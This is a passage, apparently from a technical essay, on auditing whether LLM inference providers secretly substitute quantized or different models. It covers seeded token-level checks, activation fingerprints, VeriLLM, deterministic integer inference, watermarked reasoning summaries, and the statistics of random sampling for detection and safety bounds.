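The paper's main result is that its test detects 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. An auditor who must avoid false accusations needs closer to 1,000. Detecting smaller changes takes more tokens, and a batch of several thousand usually mixes many responses, so the auditor can tell that something is wrong but not which response is affected.

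Averaging also hides rare faults. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a bug that chose at random between the top two candidates for 1% of tokens. The average score failed to detect it in Qwen3-30B-A3B when they pooled honest results from different chips. A version that counted only the most extreme scores detected it reliably with 10,000 tokens. Safety auditors would want this second kind of statistic, since one token can decide whether a model refuses.

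Fixing the seed also makes cheating harder. Without a fixed seed, an auditor can check only whether the text is about as probable as it should be. Karvonen and colleagues evaded that check almost completely by lowering a quantized model's temperature until its average score matched the expected one, but Token-DiFR still detected the change.

At temperature zero, anyone with the weights can run the check, because there are no random numbers to agree on. Karvonen and colleagues tested five public services that offer Llama 3.1 8B, using about 500,000 tokens from each. One scored close to the 16-bit reference and one close to the 8-bit version it advertised. The other three differed more from the reference, but at least two of them used an older prompt format, which may explain much of the difference. So a large difference shows that the service departs from the specification, but the cause may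 be harmless. A dishonest provider could also use the full model only for requests at temperature zero and a cheaper one for everything else.

#### When the provider uses speculative decoding

Karvonen and colleagues did not test speculative decoding, and the check as described would fail on it. The acceptance and replacement steps use their own random numbers, and the output tokens depend on what the draft model proposed. An honest provider's text would therefore often differ from the auditor's prediction, much as if the provider had used the wrong seed. Token-DiFR detects a wrong seed almost perfectly within 100 tokens, so it would probably flag honest providers.

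One remedy, proposed only in outline, is for the provider to record whether each token was an accepted draft, a replacement, or the extra token at the end of a fully accepted block. The auditor then runs both the draft and the target model over the text and computes how probable each token is, given its recorded type and the seed. The check takes only one pass per model, but the auditor needs access to the draft model too, and each variant of speculative decoding needs its own version of the calculation.

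The scheme of Daliri, Musco and Suresh, in which the two models share random numbers, would be simpler. If the shared numbers are the noise values that the auditor uses, the system outputs the token that the auditor predicts, whatever the draft model proposed, so the auditor needs neither the draft model nor a record of which tokens the target accepted. Karvonen and colleagues did not test this combination in their experiments. At temperature zero the difficulty disappears, except when the top tokens have nearly equal scores.

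#### Comparing internal states

A token gives no evidence of quantization if the original and quantized models would both have chosen it, but their internal activations still differ. In a second method, which Karvonen and colleagues call Activation-DiFR, the provider sends a short fingerprint of these activations along with the text. This method detected 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens, and it needs no shared seed.

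*VeriLLM* (Wang, Li et al., 2025) describes a similar check for networks that pay strangers' computers to run parts of a model. Other computers in the network rerun the finished text in one pass and compare internal states. The check has to allow for rounding differences between chips, so the paper compares Qwen2.5-7B on an Apple M4 and an Nvidia RTX 5090. The exponent differed in 3% of about 1,000 internal numbers. When the Nvidia chip ran a version quantized with AWQ and the Apple chip checked it against the full model, the exponent differed in 17%. The paper's limit for an honest result is 5%, which seems to leave a comfortable margin, though the test covered only one model, one pair of chips and one quantization method.

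They say a check costs about 1% as much as generation. In their timings, a check took 33 milliseconds for a response that took 1,278 milliseconds to generate, or 2.6%. Both figures are low because the check processes all tokens in parallel, though it needs about as much arithmetic as generation does.

Matching internal states show that the specified model processed the text, but not that it generated the text. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a provider could produce the text another way and then run the specified model over it to obtain valid states. VeriLLM closes this gap for greedy decoding by also checking that the tokens are the ones the recomputed states would produce. With sampling, the auditor also needs the shared seed.

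#### Exact replays, proofs and closed models

If two machines always computed identical numbers, an auditor could check for equality. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (Karim, 2026) replaces all floating-point arithmetic during inference with integer arithmetic, where the order of addition doesn't matter. The 106-billion-parameter GLM-4.5-Air gave bit-identical results on one machine and when split across three. The integer weights take 427 gigabytes, about twice as much as 16-bit weights, and Karim claims no gain in speed. The conversion also changes the model slightly. In a 512-token test of a smaller model, the integer and floating-point versions had different top choices at three positions, all near-ties. Karim leaves a full guarantee against a dishonest server for future work.

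Cryptographic proofs could provide that guarantee without the auditor having to rerun the model, but they are far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about 44 minutes to prove a single token from a 7-billion-parameter model.

All the replay methods need the model's weights, so customers can't use them on closed models, though the provider or an auditor it trusts could. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun et al., 2026) proposes a weaker check for closed models. An auditor prepares a secret watermark for each model, and the provider adds it to the short summaries of reasoning that some services show beside the answer. The auditor can later tell from a summary which model wrote it. The method depends on the provider's cooperation, and a provider could use one model for the summary and another for the answer.

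### How much a sample can show

An auditor who checks a random share a of all responses misses every one of n altered responses with probability

Pr(no altered response in the sample) = (1 − a)ⁿ

With a = 1% and n = 300, the provider's chance of escaping detection is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A service that handles a million responses a day produces 300 in 26 seconds. If its provider switched all traffic to a cheaper model, an altered response would probably be selected for audit within half a minute, though checking it would take longer. A provider that altered only ten targeted responses would escape 90% of the time.

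The calculation assumes that the check recognizes every altered response in the sample. If it recognizes only half, the auditor needs about 600 altered responses for the same 95% chance of detection. If the threshold also flags 1% of honest batches, the auditor has to retest flagged batches with more text to identify the false alarms.

The provider must also be unable to predict which responses the auditor will choose. In VeriLLM, each machine publishes a cryptographic digest that commits it to its internal states before a random draw determines which numbers it has to reveal.

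An auditor can also check the sampled responses directly for harm. If none of 3,000 randomly chosen responses is unsafe, the unsafe rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. If reviewers notice only half of all unsafe responses, that bound rises to about 0.2%. A rate of 0.1% would still mean 1,000 unsafe responses a day on a service that produces a million. The bound applies only to the sampled traffic, and a new jailbreak could change the rate the next day.

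Checking which model wrote the responses gives a different kind of limit, because it lets the auditor draw on the original's safety tests. If the service alters at most a share f of its responses, then over the audited traffic

P_service(unsafe) ≤ P_original(unsafe) + f

This holds even if every altered response is unsafe, and nobody has to recognize harm in the text. But the bound adds f to the original unsafe rate, so it is weak when unsafe responses are rare. If the auditor finds no alteration in 3,000 responses, f could still be 0.1%, and an unsafe rate of 0.01% could have risen elevenfold. To show that the rate has at most doubled, the auditor would need to find no alteration in about 30,000 responses, using a check sensitive enough to detect an alteration in any one of them.
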